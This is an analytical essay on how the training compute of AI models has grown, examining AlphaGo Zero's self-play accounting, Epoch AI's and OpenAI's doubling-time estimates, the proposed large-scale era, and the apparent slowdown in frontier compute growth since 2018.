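forward pass ≈ 2 × 361 × 9 × 256 × 256 × 80 ≈ 3.4 × 10^10 FLOP

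DeepMind updated the network 3.1 million times, using 2,048 positions each time:

network updates ≈ 3.1 × 10^6 × 2,048 × 3 × 3.4 × 10^10 ≈ 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP

For the games, assume an average of 200 moves:

generating games ≈ 29 × 10^6 × 200 × 1,600 × 3.4 × 10^10 ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The games therefore took almost 500 times as much compute as the updates. The true figure for the games is probably somewhat lower, because the program could resign lost games and reuse part of its search from one move to the next. OpenAI published no calculation for AlphaGo Zero, but the 300,000-fold increase it reported since AlexNet implies about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI must have counted the games, because the updates alone took far less compute than that.

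Two methods of estimating training compute, counting operations and multiplying chips by training time, gave nearly the same answer for AlexNet but can differ by a factor of several hundred for a self-play system. An estimate from chips and time includes the compute used to play the games, as long as it covers the chips that played them. An operation count based on training examples leaves that compute out unless the analyst adds a term for it.

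For questions about cost or about how much hardware developers were willing to use, the right figure is the higher one, which includes the compute used to generate AlphaGo Zero's games. DeepMind's computers had to generate those games during the training run, and anyone repeating the run would have to pay for them. The argument for leaving them out is that counting only network updates treats every model's data as given, and nobody counts the effort that went into AlexNet's photographs or GPT-3's text. However, people took those photographs and wrote that text for other reasons, not as part of a training run.

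### Two high points on the chart

In a forum discussion of the 2022 paper, a reader objected that the AlphaGo systems played "a huge role" in the large-scale trend. The reader thought DeepMind had been much more willing to devote compute to AlphaGo than anyone had been for any other model. In the paper's spreadsheet, AlphaGo Master used 22 times as much compute as any earlier model. AlphaGo Zero used twice as much as Master later in 2017 and held the record for almost four years, until August 2021. By late 2021 five models had passed it, all of them language models, and the largest used only four times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

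High points like these steepen a trend line if the data end in 2017, but flatten one that runs from 2015 to 2022. The same two programs could therefore make OpenAI's doubling time too short and the 2022 paper's doubling time for large-scale models too long.

How long AlphaGo Zero held the record for training compute depends on the estimate. GPT-3, from May 2020, used 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so AlphaGo Zero could have kept the record until 2021 only if the spreadsheet listed a higher figure for it. The rough count of 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP for the games is consistent with this. OpenAI's figure is about half that count, and under it GPT-3 took the record.

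The objection is weaker for OpenAI's trend than for the later one. OpenAI's chart doesn't include AlphaGo Master, and AlphaGo Zero has only a modest effect on the fitted line. A regression on the eleven systems for which OpenAI published calculations, plus AlphaGo Zero at 1,800 petaflop/s-days, gives a doubling time of 3.3 months. Leaving out AlphaGo Zero raises it to 3.7 months. Leaving out DQN, the unusually small Atari program from 2013, instead gives 3.6 months, and leaving out both gives 4.2 months. This calculation omits AlphaZero, for which OpenAI gave no number and which may steepen the original line a little more. AlphaGo Zero explains only a small part of the gap between OpenAI's 3.4 months and the later estimates of about six.

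Jaime Sevilla replied that he was personally sympathetic to the view that both programs were off-trend. He said that including them in the regression on all models did not change the central estimate of the slope but made the data much noisier. He also pointed to a test in the paper's appendix that uses only record-setting models, which used more compute than any earlier model.

### Growth with and without the two programs

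The table combines that test with results from Epoch AI's 2024 analysis of frontier models, which it defines as those among the ten largest by training compute at release. The doubling times for frontier models are calculated from the published growth rates.

| Models and period | With both programs | Without them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Record-setting models, 2016 to 2022 | 8.5 months | 7.5 months |
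| Frontier models, 2010 to May 2024, single trend | 5.3× a year (5.0 months) | 5.3× a year (5.0 months) |
| Frontier models after a change of slope in 2018 | 3.3× a year (6.9 months) | 4.2× a year (5.8 months) |
| Frontier models after a change of slope and a jump in 2018 | 4.4× a year (5.7 months) | 4.8× a year (5.3 months) |

For record-setting models, Sevilla and colleagues found that the line fits much better without the two programs. R², the share of the variation in log compute that the line accounts for, rises from 0.66 to 0.93. Removing them also increases the number of record-setting models from seven to nine, because several later models used less compute than AlphaGo Zero and count as records only when it is excluded.

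The appendix's text gives a doubling time of one year with both programs included, but its table gives 8.5 months. The table also gives 7.1 months as the upper end of the interval without them, which must be an error because the central estimate is 7.5 months. The accompanying range of slopes suggests an upper end of about 12 months. With both programs included, the interval runs from 2.3 to 19.3 months, so the data hardly constrain the growth rate.

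Removing the points furthest from a line nearly always improves the fit, so the better fit doesn't prove that the AlphaGo systems were exceptional. The comparison with earlier years is more useful. The compute used to train record-setting models doubled every 7.2 months from 2009 to 2016, almost the same as the 7.5 months found afterward without the AlphaGo systems. Including them raises the later figure to 8.5 months, which makes growth appear to slow after 2016, but with only seven models in each period, even that difference could be noise.

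In the frontier data, the two programs have no visible effect on growth over the whole period, but they affect estimates of when and how much it slowed. Epoch AI wrote that they "single-handedly warp the trend", making growth look faster before their release and slower afterward. The estimated later growth rate is 3.3× a year with the programs (90% interval 2.8× to 4.1×) and 4.2× without them (3.6× to 4.9×). Although the intervals overlap, over five years the lower rate multiplies compute by about 400 and the higher rate by about 1,300.

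About half of this difference comes from the shape of the fitted trend. If the lines before and after the break have to meet in January 2018, just after AlphaGo Zero came out, the two programs raise the meeting point, so the later line starts too high and is too flat. When Epoch AI allowed the trend to jump as well as change slope, the rates were much closer together, at 4.4× and 4.8×.

Epoch AI left both programs out of its preferred estimate, calling them "non-central examples of modern machine learning" because DeepMind trained them to play a game and used most of the compute to simulate games that generated data. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, also learned by playing a game, but Epoch AI names only the two AlphaGo programs as exclusions. Those two differed mainly in how far above the trend they were. Leaving them out is reasonable for estimating how training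 compute grew for typical frontier models, but not for finding the most compute that any developer was willing to use.

### Why did the listed figure fall?

*Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, April 2024) listed AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as the first two models above 10^23 FLOP, each trained with more than ten times as much compute as any earlier model. The frontier analysis, which used data up to May 2024, still treated them as high outliers. Epoch AI's current page on the trend lists AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP and AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP. The AlphaGo Zero figure is about 1/250 of OpenAI's estimate.

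The new figure for AlphaGo Zero agrees to two digits with the calculation for network updates alone, so Epoch AI has almost certainly stopped counting the compute used to play the games.

AlphaZero, the successor that also learned chess and shogi, supports the same conclusion. DeepMind trained its Go network with 700,000 updates of 4,096 positions each, and the network was half as deep as the larger AlphaGo Zero network. The updates alone come to about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP, a third more than the 1.1 × 10^20 that Epoch AI lists.

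By August 2026, another Epoch AI page listed that figure, 1.1 × 10^20 operations, next to a count of 5,064 chips. DeepMind used 5,000 of those chips to play games and only 64 to train the network. At the peak speed of the game-playing chips, 5,064 chips could perform that many operations in about four minutes, whereas the training run took many hours. The page therefore lists the hardware for the whole process but the compute for only a very small part of it.

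Epoch AI most likely changed AlphaGo Zero's entry between May 2024 and August 2026, but its public documentation doesn't include the reason. The three entries in Epoch AI's *Changelog*, from June 2024 to July 2025, cover the documentation and the presentation of the data, and none mentions AlphaGo. Epoch AI says the notes on individual estimates are in the downloadable database, so any explanation is probably there.

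The written rules suggest how it could have happened. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, but its standard formula has no term for generating games, and its rules don't cover self-play. An older version of the rules, the *Epoch Database Guide*, already allowed estimates from "backpropagation gradient updates", meaning updates to the network. Someone who applied the standard formula to AlphaGo Zero would get 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP without deciding to change policy.

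Epoch AI doesn't seem to have applied this accounting to every system. It lists AlphaStar at 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, within the range of the hardware-based estimates that Lyzhov and his commenters discussed. It also lists AlphaGo Lee, the version from 2016, at 1.9 × 10^21, three times its figure for the far stronger AlphaGo Zero. Its figure for Neural Architecture Search, 2.2 × 10^21, is close to what OpenAI got by counting all 12,800 candidate networks. Comparing AlphaGo Zero with any of these systems on the current list can therefore be misleading.

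### What the lower figure changes

On the listed figures, AlphaGo Zero was only the fifth-largest model when it came out, behind Google's translation system, Neural Architecture Search, AlphaGo Lee and an image network called JFT. AlphaGo Master was tenth. Between AlphaGo Fan in October 2015 and AlphaGo Zero two years later, compute rose about 420-fold by OpenAI's estimate but only 1.7-fold by the current one. With the current estimate, the very steep large-scale trend before 2018, which had a doubling time of 3.0 months, would largely disappear.

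Using the lower figure has much the same effect on the trend in record-setting models as removing the two programs. Nine models on Epoch AI's current list set records between January 2016 and February 2022, counting only the largest when several came out on the same day. A regression on these nine gives a doubling time of 7.8 months and an R² of 0.86, close to the 7.5 months and 0.93 that Sevilla and colleagues found without the AlphaGo programs.

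The trend for all notable models hardly depends on the AlphaGo systems. It is fitted to 428 models, and AlphaGo Zero is not near either end of the period, so even a 250-fold change in its compute shifts the slope by well under 0.01 orders of magnitude a year.

The fast growth OpenAI found doesn't disappear either. With AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, the regression on twelve of OpenAI's systems gives a doubling time of 4.0 months instead of 3.3. The doubling time varies much more when it is calculated from only a first and a last system, as the table shows. The table uses the compute figures Epoch AI lists, except for OpenAI's estimate in the first row.

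| From | To | Growth | Months | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet, September 2012 | AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 (OpenAI's estimate) | about 320,000× | 61 | 3.3 months |
| AlexNet | AlphaGo Zero (current listing) | about 1,400× | 61 | 5.8 months |
| AlexNet | Google's translation system, September 2016 | about 14,000× | 48 | 3.5 months |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt, an image network, May 2018 | about 19,000× | 67 | 4.7 months |
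| SB-LM, a language model, June 2007 | Google's translation system | about 4,700× | 111 | 9.1 months |

With the lower figure, AlphaGo Zero no longer supports a doubling time of 3.3 months, but Google's translation system, from a year earlier, gives almost the same doubling time. OpenAI's compute estimate for that system was rough, and its plausible range gives doubling times from 3.1 to 3.9 months.

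Endpoint comparisons are crude because they use only two models, so an error or an unusual project at either end directly affects the result. They also depend on the end date. No model on the list used more compute than Google's translation system until ResNeXt, 19 months later, which used only 1.3 times as much. A comparison that ends in September 2016 stops just after a big jump and leaves out the long pause that a comparison ending in May 2018 includes.

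The starting point matters just as much. AlexNet is the traditional choice because of its influence, but it wasn't the largest model of its time. Epoch AI estimates that SB-LM had used three times as much compute five years earlier. Starting from SB-LM instead, and ending with the same system, raises the doubling time from 3.5 months to 9.1.

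## Are the boundaries between the eras real?

Training compute did start growing faster around 2010, though the data aren't precise enough to date the change to within a few years. The evidence that large-scale models split off from the rest in late 2015 is much weaker. The rule that defines large-scale models would pick out a group of high-compute models in almost any dataset, and on Epoch AI's current figures it also picks out models from 2013 and 2014.

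### AlexNet or 2010?

OpenAI dated the start of the modern era to 2012, the year of AlexNet. Histories of deep learning often do the same, because AlexNet was large, ran on GPUs and clearly beat older methods. Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 instead, arguing in an appendix that earlier models already had some or all of these features.

According to the appendix, models as large as AlexNet had existed since the early 2000s. The oldest example, an object detector from 2001, combined many simple features and was not a deep network. The other two examples are neural networks from 2009 and 2010. AlexNet wasn't unusually deep either. Dan Cireşan and colleagues built networks with up to nine hidden layers in 2010, compared with eight in AlexNet.

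Researchers had explained by 2005 how GPUs could help with large models. By 2006 they were using GPUs to train convolutional networks, the type AlexNet belongs to, and in 2009 another group used them to train a network with 100 million parameters. Some of the early networks also beat their rivals by wide margins, including Cireşan's on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a 2010 language model on text from the *Wall Street Journal*.

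Speech recognition changed before AlexNet too. Researchers held a workshop on deep learning for speech in 2009, and in 2012 four leading laboratories published a joint paper arguing that it would bring major advances. Sevilla and colleagues conclude that most of the field had accepted this view by early 2012, some months before AlexNet won its contest.

This history shows that deep learning didn't begin with AlexNet, but it doesn't single out 2010 as the starting year. The early work on GPUs could just as well support a start in 2006, and the speech workshop a start in 2009. It is also a history of methods, and researchers could have adopted new methods several years before or after compute started growing faster.

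The compute data give nearly the same growth rates for either date. The table shows doubling times for all models, with 95% intervals.

| Data split at the start of | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 21.3 months (16.2 to 31.3), 19 models | 5.6 months (5.0 to 6.2), 98 models |
| 2012 | 19.6 months (15.6 to 25.0), 26 models | 5.7 months (4.9 to 6.7), 91 models |

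The shortest plausible doubling time before the split is 15.6 months and the longest after it is 6.7 months, so the change in growth rate is about as well supported as any finding from the dataset. But the table provides little evidence about when the change happened, because moving the split by two years reassigns only seven models.

The heights of the fitted lines are more informative. If growth changed speed without a jump, the two lines should meet at the date of the change. With the split at 2012, the earlier line ends at 3 × 10^15 FLOP and the later one starts at 10^17, about 33 times higher. With the split at 2010, the gap is only fivefold. Extended backwards, the later line crosses the earlier one in mid-2008 for both splits, or in mid-2009 if the later line excludes the large-scale models. This favours 2010 over 2012, and perhaps an even earlier date.

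However, the crossing point could easily be off by several years. Epoch AI's current list includes five models from 2010, all released within five months of one another. Their training compute ranges from 3.5 × 10^14 to 5.4 × 10^16 FLOP, a factor of about 150, which is equivalent to more than three years of growth at the new rate.

Two older language models make the date less certain again. Epoch AI estimates that KN-LM and SB-LM, both from June 2007, took 7.7 × 10^17 and 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP to train, on 400 and 1,500 processors respectively. Both took more compute than AlexNet. Neither model can have been in the 2022 dataset, because the line through its record-setting models had reached only 3 × 10^14 FLOP by 2009. If the boundary depended on the largest training runs, these two would move it to 2007 or earlier. But they are not deep-learning models. They predict a word from counts of how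 often it followed the preceding words, and they took so much compute because they used a lot of hardware and text.

### A sharp bend or a gradual one?

Training compute may have accelerated gradually over five or ten years, as one field after another moved to GPUs, rather than on a particular date. Two straight lines would fit such a curve fairly well. Sevilla and colleagues report "no noticeable discontinuities" in the transition, which is at least as consistent with a gradual change as with a sudden one. They did not fit a curve for comparison, and the comparison would probably have been inconclusive, because they had only 19 models from the 58 years before 2010.

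The acceleration doesn't seem to have lasted long after 2010. Compute doubled every 5.3 months between 2010 and 2016 and every 6.7 months between 2016 and 2022, though the intervals overlap. If growth had still been speeding up, the second doubling time should have been shorter. So the change from slow to fast growth was probably complete by the early 2010s, whether it took one year or ten.

### What the large-scale rule does

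A model counts as large-scale if its log compute is at least 0.76 standard deviations above the mean for models published at about the same time. Sevilla and colleagues applied this rule only from late 2015 onward, starting with AlphaGo Fan.

Sevilla and colleagues had already marked the large-scale models by eye, and then chose a threshold that reproduced their selection. In the LessWrong discussion of their paper, Jaime Sevilla called the method "half intuition and half convenience" and gave the threshold as 0.72.

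A rule of this kind always produces a higher group. If the children in each school year were split into the tallest quarter and the rest, a chart of their average heights over several years would show two rising lines with a gap between them, but that doesn't mean there are two kinds of children.

If all models from 2016 to 2022 belonged to a single group, with their log compute following a bell curve around one trend line, the rule would label about 22% of them large-scale, because that share of a bell curve lies more than 0.76 standard deviations above the mean. In the actual data, 19 of 79 models (24%) were large-scale.

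The gap between the groups is also about what a single group would produce. The published regression for those years implies a scatter of roughly 1.35 orders of magnitude (OOMs) around the line, assuming that the models are evenly spread over time. On a bell curve, the average of the values above the threshold is about 1.7 standard deviations higher than the average of those below it:

1.7 × 1.35 ≈ 2.3 OOMs

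Sevilla and colleagues put the gap at two to three orders of magnitude.

The large-scale line starts about 1,300 times above the regular-scale line in 2016 and ends about 30 times above it in 2022. A single group of models with constant scatter would not explain why this gap narrows. The largest models were unusually far ahead in 2016 and 2017, and less so later. Companies may have made a lasting change in how they trained their biggest models, after which everyone else caught up. Alternatively, a few exceptional projects may have come at the start.

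### Moving the threshold

When readers questioned the choice of threshold, Sevilla and colleagues added an analysis with two lower ones.

| Threshold | Large-scale models | Their doubling time (95% interval) | Regular-scale models | Their doubling time (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.76 | 20 | 10.3 months (7.6 to 21.9) | 63 | 6.0 months (4.6 to 8.5) |
| 0.60 | 26 | 10.7 months (7.8 to 19.5) | 57 | 6.0 months (4.6 to 8.6) |
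| 0.54 | 32 | 11.6 months (8.3 to 22.1) | 51 | 6.7 months (4.9 to 9.9) |

In their online summary, Sevilla and colleagues present this as a way to check whether the large-scale trend is just noise, and find the results "at least somewhat robust". The doubling times are stable. At each threshold, compute grew more slowly among the largest models than among the others, although the intervals overlap a little.

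But stable doubling times don't show that there are two groups. Splitting off the tallest third of schoolchildren instead of the tallest quarter would also give similar growth curves. The analysis also doesn't test the starting date, since all three versions begin at the same time.

The number of models in each row is more informative. If large-scale models formed a separate group, few models would lie between that group and the rest, and moving the threshold through the gap would reclassify hardly any. But lowering the threshold from 0.76 to 0.54 reclassifies 12 of the 83 models, while a single bell curve would have about six in that range. The data are, if anything, unusually crowded where the gap should be, though the difference is small enough that chance may explain part of it.

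This crowding shows in the thirteen models that Sevilla and colleagues consider borderline, including OpenAI Five, the image generator DALL-E and Google's language models Switch, GShard and T5-3B.

### The objections on LessWrong

The commenter StellaAthena found the distinction "rather suspicious". The paper seemed to her to have relabelled a handful of the most expensive models each year. She asked why Microsoft's Turing-NLG, the open-source model GPT-J, GShard and Switch did not count as large-scale, unless it was because they weren't the largest models of their year. A second commenter, A Ray, thought the paper had made some effort to separate the eras but agreed that these four models fitted better in the large-scale group.

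The published trend lines mostly support the objection, because GShard and Switch are much closer to the large-scale trend, which the paper left them out of, than to the regular-scale one. On Epoch AI's current figures, Switch took about 23 times as much compute as the regular-scale line predicts for January 2021, and about a quarter of what the large-scale line predicts. GShard took 28 times as much as the regular-scale line predicts, and between a fifth and a quarter of what the large-scale line predicts. Turing-NLG lies roughly midway between the two lines.

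Sevilla replied that suspicion was reasonable, but stood by the distinction. He believed companies had abruptly raised their budgets for certain flagship models around 2016. He did not consider the single-trend reading unreasonable, but thought it explained the jumps around 2016 less well. The paper's conclusion is more tentative than his reply: "we are not confident in the distinction between large-scale and regular-scale models".

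### Did money create a separate category?

The case for a separate category therefore depends heavily on funding. But the training costs that Sevilla and colleagues cite for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaStar and GPT-3 are based largely on the compute estimates, so those costs aren't independent evidence of a jump in compute.

Sevilla and colleagues also mention an estimate that fits the argument less well, which is that Google's T5 language-model project might have cost $10 million in cloud computing. That is more than twice the $4.6 million they give for GPT-3, but the largest T5 model used only about a tenth as much compute as GPT-3, and the smaller T5-3B is on the list of borderline models. The comparison is loose, because the T5 estimate covers the whole project and the GPT-3 one covers only training, but it shows that a big budget doesn't always go with a big final training run. A threshold based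 on the final run's compute is therefore a poor way to define the category if it is meant to capture what companies were willing to spend.

Corporate money wasn't always necessary either. Epoch AI estimates that Libratus, a 2017 poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, took 5.5 × 10^20 FLOP. That is more than the 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP it lists for AlphaGo Fan, the model that supposedly opened the Large-Scale Era. SB-LM used 1,500 processors in 2007, which suggests that very large training jobs existed well before 2015, although not for neural networks.

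It remains plausible that DeepMind's managers treated AlphaGo differently from an ordinary research project. But a few showpiece projects would explain that even if there was no new trend that other companies followed.

### Was there a 2014 model as large as AlphaGo Fan?

Epoch AI's current list seems to contain a counterexample to the late-2015 boundary. SNM-skip, a Google language model dated 3 December 2014, used an estimated 3.0 × 10^20 FLOP. AlphaGo Fan, released ten months later, used only about 27% more. Compute that doubled every 5.6 months would have more than tripled in that time. If the estimate for SNM-skip is right, the record for training compute did not jump in late 2015.

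The estimate is almost certainly wrong, because of how SNM-skip works. Google's *Skip-gram Language Modeling Using Sparse Non-negative Matrix Probability Estimation* (2014) introduced the method. Like SB-LM, SNM-skip predicts the next word from counts, but it can also use groups of words with gaps between them. To predict "dog" at the end of "the quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", one clue might be "brown", then any two words, then "over the lazy". The model stores a number for each pairing of a clue with a word that followed it in the training text, and these numbers count as its parameters.

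There are a great many of them. In a conference paper on the method, Shazeer, Pelemans and Chelba, in *Sparse Non-negative Matrix Language Modeling For Skip-grams*, report 62 billion parameters for one version of the model and a training text of about 0.8 billion words. The usual formula of six operations per parameter per word then gives

6 × 62 × 10^9 × 0.8 × 10^9 ≈ 3.0 × 10^20 FLOP

which matches the listed figure to two digits. Epoch AI most likely used this formula.

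The formula holds for dense models, in which every parameter is used to process every example. SNM-skip looks up only the clues present in the current sentence, so it uses almost none of its 62 billion parameters for any one word. Shazeer and colleagues also found a way to restrict training updates to pairings that occur in the text, which reduces the work by a factor of about 800,000, the number of words in the vocabulary.

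The dense formula gives 370 billion operations per word for SNM-skip, which is far too high. The training procedure adjusts up to 31 weights for each pairing of a clue and a word. If a word has about 100 clues and each adjustment takes ten operations, that makes up to 31,000 operations per word, or about 2.5 × 10^13 FLOP for one pass through the text. The number of clues and the operations per adjustment are guesses, but even if the result is a thousand times too low, SNM-skip used less compute than AlexNet.

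The training times are also evidence that the dense formula overestimates SNM-skip's compute. A version of SNM-skip with 33 billion parameters trained in 24 hours, while a neural network with 20 billion parameters took 240 hours on the same text. The formula would give SNM-skip about 1.65 times as much compute as the neural network, even though it trained in a tenth of the time.

Epoch AI describes the formula in its rules as a heuristic for dense models, and it counts only the active connections in mixture-of-experts models. The same reasoning applies to SNM-skip, so its entry shouldn't count as evidence against a jump in 2015.

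### Testing the jump without SNM-skip

Without SNM-skip, the largest model on the list before AlphaGo Fan is Seq2Seq, Google's translation model of September 2014, at 5.6 × 10^19 FLOP. AlphaGo Fan used 6.8 times as much compute about a year later. Doubling every 5.6 months would have raised the record by a factor of 4.8 in that time, so AlphaGo Fan used only about 1.4 times as much compute as the trend would predict.

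That result depends on the figure for Seq2Seq, which is seven times OpenAI's estimate of roughly 8 × 10^18 FLOP. If OpenAI's estimate is right, the previous record was 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, for a Microsoft image network from February 2015. AlphaGo Fan, eight months later, then used 16 times as much compute, about six times the amount expected from the trend. That excess would be noticeable, but it is far smaller than the gap of two to three orders of magnitude between the large-scale and regular-scale lines.

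Sevilla and colleagues did not apply the threshold of 0.76 to the years before AlphaGo, but it can be tested there too. On Epoch AI's list without SNM-skip, AlphaGo Fan is about 1.4 standard deviations above the models published within two years of it. Seq2Seq is also about 1.4 above, or 0.8 with OpenAI's lower estimate. The two VGG image networks of 2014 are about 1.0 above, and DistBelief NNLM, a language model from January 2013, is about 1.1 above. All of these models would count as large-scale, but AlexNet, at 0.5, would not.

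The next table compares some of the largest models of their time with the trend line for ordinary models. The trend line is the 2022 paper's line for 2010 to 2016 followed by its regular-scale line, and the two meet at 3 × 10^18 FLOP. The compute figures for the models are the ones Epoch AI lists now.

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the trend line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
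| AlexNet | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10^17 | about 26× |
| DistBelief NNLM | January 2013 | 2.6 × 10^18 | about 90× |
| Seq2Seq | September 2014 | 5.6 × 10^19 | about 150× |
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3.8 × 10^20 | about 190× |
| AlphaGo Lee | January 2016 | 1.9 × 10^21 | about 570× |
| Google's translation system | September 2016 | 6.6 × 10^21 | about 780× |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | about 200× |

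Before late 2015, at least one model had already used 100 or more times the compute of a typical one, unless the Seq2Seq estimate is too high (OpenAI's figure would put Seq2Seq at about 20 times the trend line). The lead of the largest models grew about fourfold during 2016, but by 2020 it had shrunk to its level at the time of AlphaGo Fan. The later multiples may be slightly too high, because the trend line after 2016 leaves out the large-scale models. On these figures, 2016 looks more like a temporary surge than the start of a lasting separate trend.

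AlphaGo Zero, released in October 2017, is the strongest evidence for something exceptional. It was about 4,000 times above the line, further than any model in the table, if its self-play games count as training, but only about 17 times above if they don't.

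## How fast has training compute at the frontier grown since 2018?

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about four- to fivefold a year since 2018, more slowly than in the years before. Most of the evidence comes from a re-analysis that Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán published at Epoch AI in May 2024, which used more than three times as many compute estimates as the 2022 paper. They dropped that paper's division into regular-scale and large-scale models and tested directly whether growth had changed pace. The figures for 2025 and 2026 are much less certain, because the leading companies disclose little about how they train their models.

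### From a threshold to a running top ten

Under the 2022 rule for large-scale models, a model's label depended on what else was in the database. Adding a few small university models could change whether an existing entry counted as large-scale, even though its own compute estimate stayed the same.

Epoch AI replaced this with a simpler rule: a frontier model is one that was among the ten largest ever by training compute when it came out. Small models can't affect that list, and one exceptional model takes up only one of the ten places. Epoch AI also thought the new group was closer to what people intuitively mean by the frontier. Its data page now uses "large-scale" in a different sense, for any model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP.

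Under the new definition, the training compute of frontier models grew 5.3× a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90% interval from 4.9× to 5.7×. The old definition gives 3.7× a year on the same data (3.4× to 4.0×). Compounded over the whole period, the difference between the two rates amounts to a factor of almost 200. The training compute of all notable models grew 4.1× a year.

The top-10 cutoff is arbitrary, but Epoch AI found growth of 5.2× to 5.4× a year for every cutoff from the top 5 to the top 20.

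However, the database has many more models from recent years, so any rule with a fixed number of places, such as the top ten, is stricter for those years. This check can't detect that effect. On Epoch AI's current list, about half of the 24 models from 2013 and 2014 were among the ten largest when they came out, compared with about a fifth (22 of 123) of the models from 2022 and 2023.

This matters because models scatter by about 1.8 orders of magnitude (OOMs) around the trend. If the scatter follows a bell curve, moving from the top half to the top fifth adds about 0.14 OOMs a year to the slope, which is more than the 0.11 OOM gap between 5.3× and 4.1× a year. Some of the effect is real, since more groups train notable models now than in 2013, and some probably reflects better coverage. Either way, the faster growth of frontier models since 2010 isn't good evidence that the biggest developers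 scaled up faster than everyone else.

### Four curves and a penalty

To find out whether growth had changed pace after 2010, Epoch AI fitted four curves to the logarithm of training compute:

- a straight line, for a constant growth rate
- a line with a kink, where the growth rate changes on one date
- two separate lines, where compute can also jump to a new level on that date
- a hyperbola, where the growth rate keeps rising

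A kinked line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has more adjustable parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) corrects for this:

BIC = number of parameters × ln(number of models) − 2 × ln(likelihood)

The likelihood is how probable the observed data would be if the curve were correct. A lower BIC is better. With 333 notable models, each extra parameter adds 5.8 points to the BIC, so it is worth including only if it improves the fit by more than that.

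Epoch AI also used ten-fold cross-validation. It split the models into ten groups, fitted each curve to nine and measured the curve's prediction error on the tenth. A curve that only fits the noise in its own data does poorly on this test. Epoch AI then repeated the BIC comparison on 1,000 bootstrap samples and counted how often each curve beat the straight line. The break date could differ between samples, but at least ten models had to fall on each side of it.

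The table gives the results, with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero left out of the frontier group. The prediction errors are in squared OOMs.

| Curve | Notable: BIC | Notable: prediction error | Notable: beats straight line | Frontier: BIC | Frontier: prediction error | Frontier: beats straight line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | 1,351.9 | 3.27 | – | 222.4 | 0.53 | – |
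| Kink | 1,358.1 | 3.27 | 42% | 201.5 | 0.51 | 100% |
| Jump | 1,361.3 | 3.28 | 46% | 203.2 | 0.54 | 100% |
| Hyperbola | 1,354.5 | 3.24 | 24% | 261.6 | 0.76 | 0% |

For notable models, no curve does reliably better than the straight line. The data barely constrain the date of the kink, with an interval from November 2013 to October 2023. In some samples, the growth rate after the kink exceeded 100,000× a year, which can happen when the last segment covers only a few months.

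By contrast, a chi-squared test suggests that a kink or jump would improve the fit this much by chance only about 1% of the time. But the test overstates the evidence for a break when analysts have searched for the break date that fits best. Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't rule out an acceleration.

For frontier models, the kinked line fits better than the straight one by 21 points, and it fits better in every bootstrap sample. The best-fitting date for the kink is January 2018, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019. After the kink, compute grew 4.2× a year (3.6× to 4.9×), doubling every 5.8 months. The hyperbola fits far worse than the straight line, so these data don't support a continually rising growth rate at the frontier.

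Cross-validation gives this slowdown much less support. A kink reduces the prediction error only from 0.53 to 0.51, and a jump increases it slightly. Epoch AI found a similar conflict in Google DeepMind's models alone, where the BIC strongly favoured a break but cross-validation didn't, and Epoch AI kept the straight line. The slowdown across the whole frontier is probably real, but the article gives the BIC too much weight when it calls the evidence "strong".

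### An earlier finding from the same data

Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, had already found a slowdown. He kept only models that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. For these models, a kinked line fit better than a straight one by 32 points on the Bayesian information criterion, where he counted a difference of 5 to 10 as strong evidence. Using the related Akaike information criterion, he put the chance that the straight line was better at one in fifty million.

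That probability comes from comparing only two curves and depends on their errors meeting the formula's assumptions. It doesn't show that a single sharp kink is the right description. Lohn also used Epoch AI's database, so the two results aren't independent.

Lohn's definition is more sensitive to outliers than a top-ten definition, because one record raises the threshold for every later model. If AlphaGo Zero set the record at OpenAI's estimate, a model from 2018 or 2019 needed at least 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP to qualify, which excludes GPT-2 and most other large models of those years. Lohn doesn't mention removing the AlphaGo programs, so they probably made the slowdown he found look sharper.

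### Why might growth have slowed?

Epoch AI suggests there was a "compute overhang" until about 2018, meaning that researchers ran smaller experiments than the available hardware allowed. Once they saw that larger networks gave better results, they could scale up quickly on small but growing groups of GPUs. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed better chips and large, purpose-built clusters, which took longer to arrange. Epoch AI calls this explanation plausible but isn't confident in it.

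The current list partly supports this account. Google's translation system reached 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP in September 2016, and three years later the record was only 1.3 times higher. NVIDIA's Megatron models then passed 10^22 in September 2019, and AlphaStar had reached 1.1 × 10^23 by the end of October, so the record rose more than tenfold in six weeks. The long pause just below 10^22 FLOP fits the idea that developers had to wait for new clusters, but the sudden rise afterwards doesn't look much like the slower, steady growth that the kinked line describes.

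Lohn emphasised cost and diminishing returns. Using OpenAI's published results for a set of programming problems, he estimated that a $10 million model would solve 64% of them, a $100 million model 74% and a trillion-dollar model 91%. He thought companies were becoming reluctant to pay for such small gains, and noted that OpenAI had said in 2023 that it wasn't training GPT-5.

Diminishing returns may have discouraged some spending, but they didn't stop larger training runs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million. Lohn's more cautious claim, that it was unlikely anyone could train a model large enough to return to the trend of the 2010s, has held up better.

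### Has growth slowed or not?

The 2024 article reports strong evidence that growth slowed around 2018, but ends by arguing for a trend "that has not slowed down in recent years". These statements are compatible because the second concerns only the years after the slowdown.

| Models | Period | Growth a year | 90% interval | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier | 2010 to June 2020 | 6.9× | 5.9× to 8.0× | 4.3 months |
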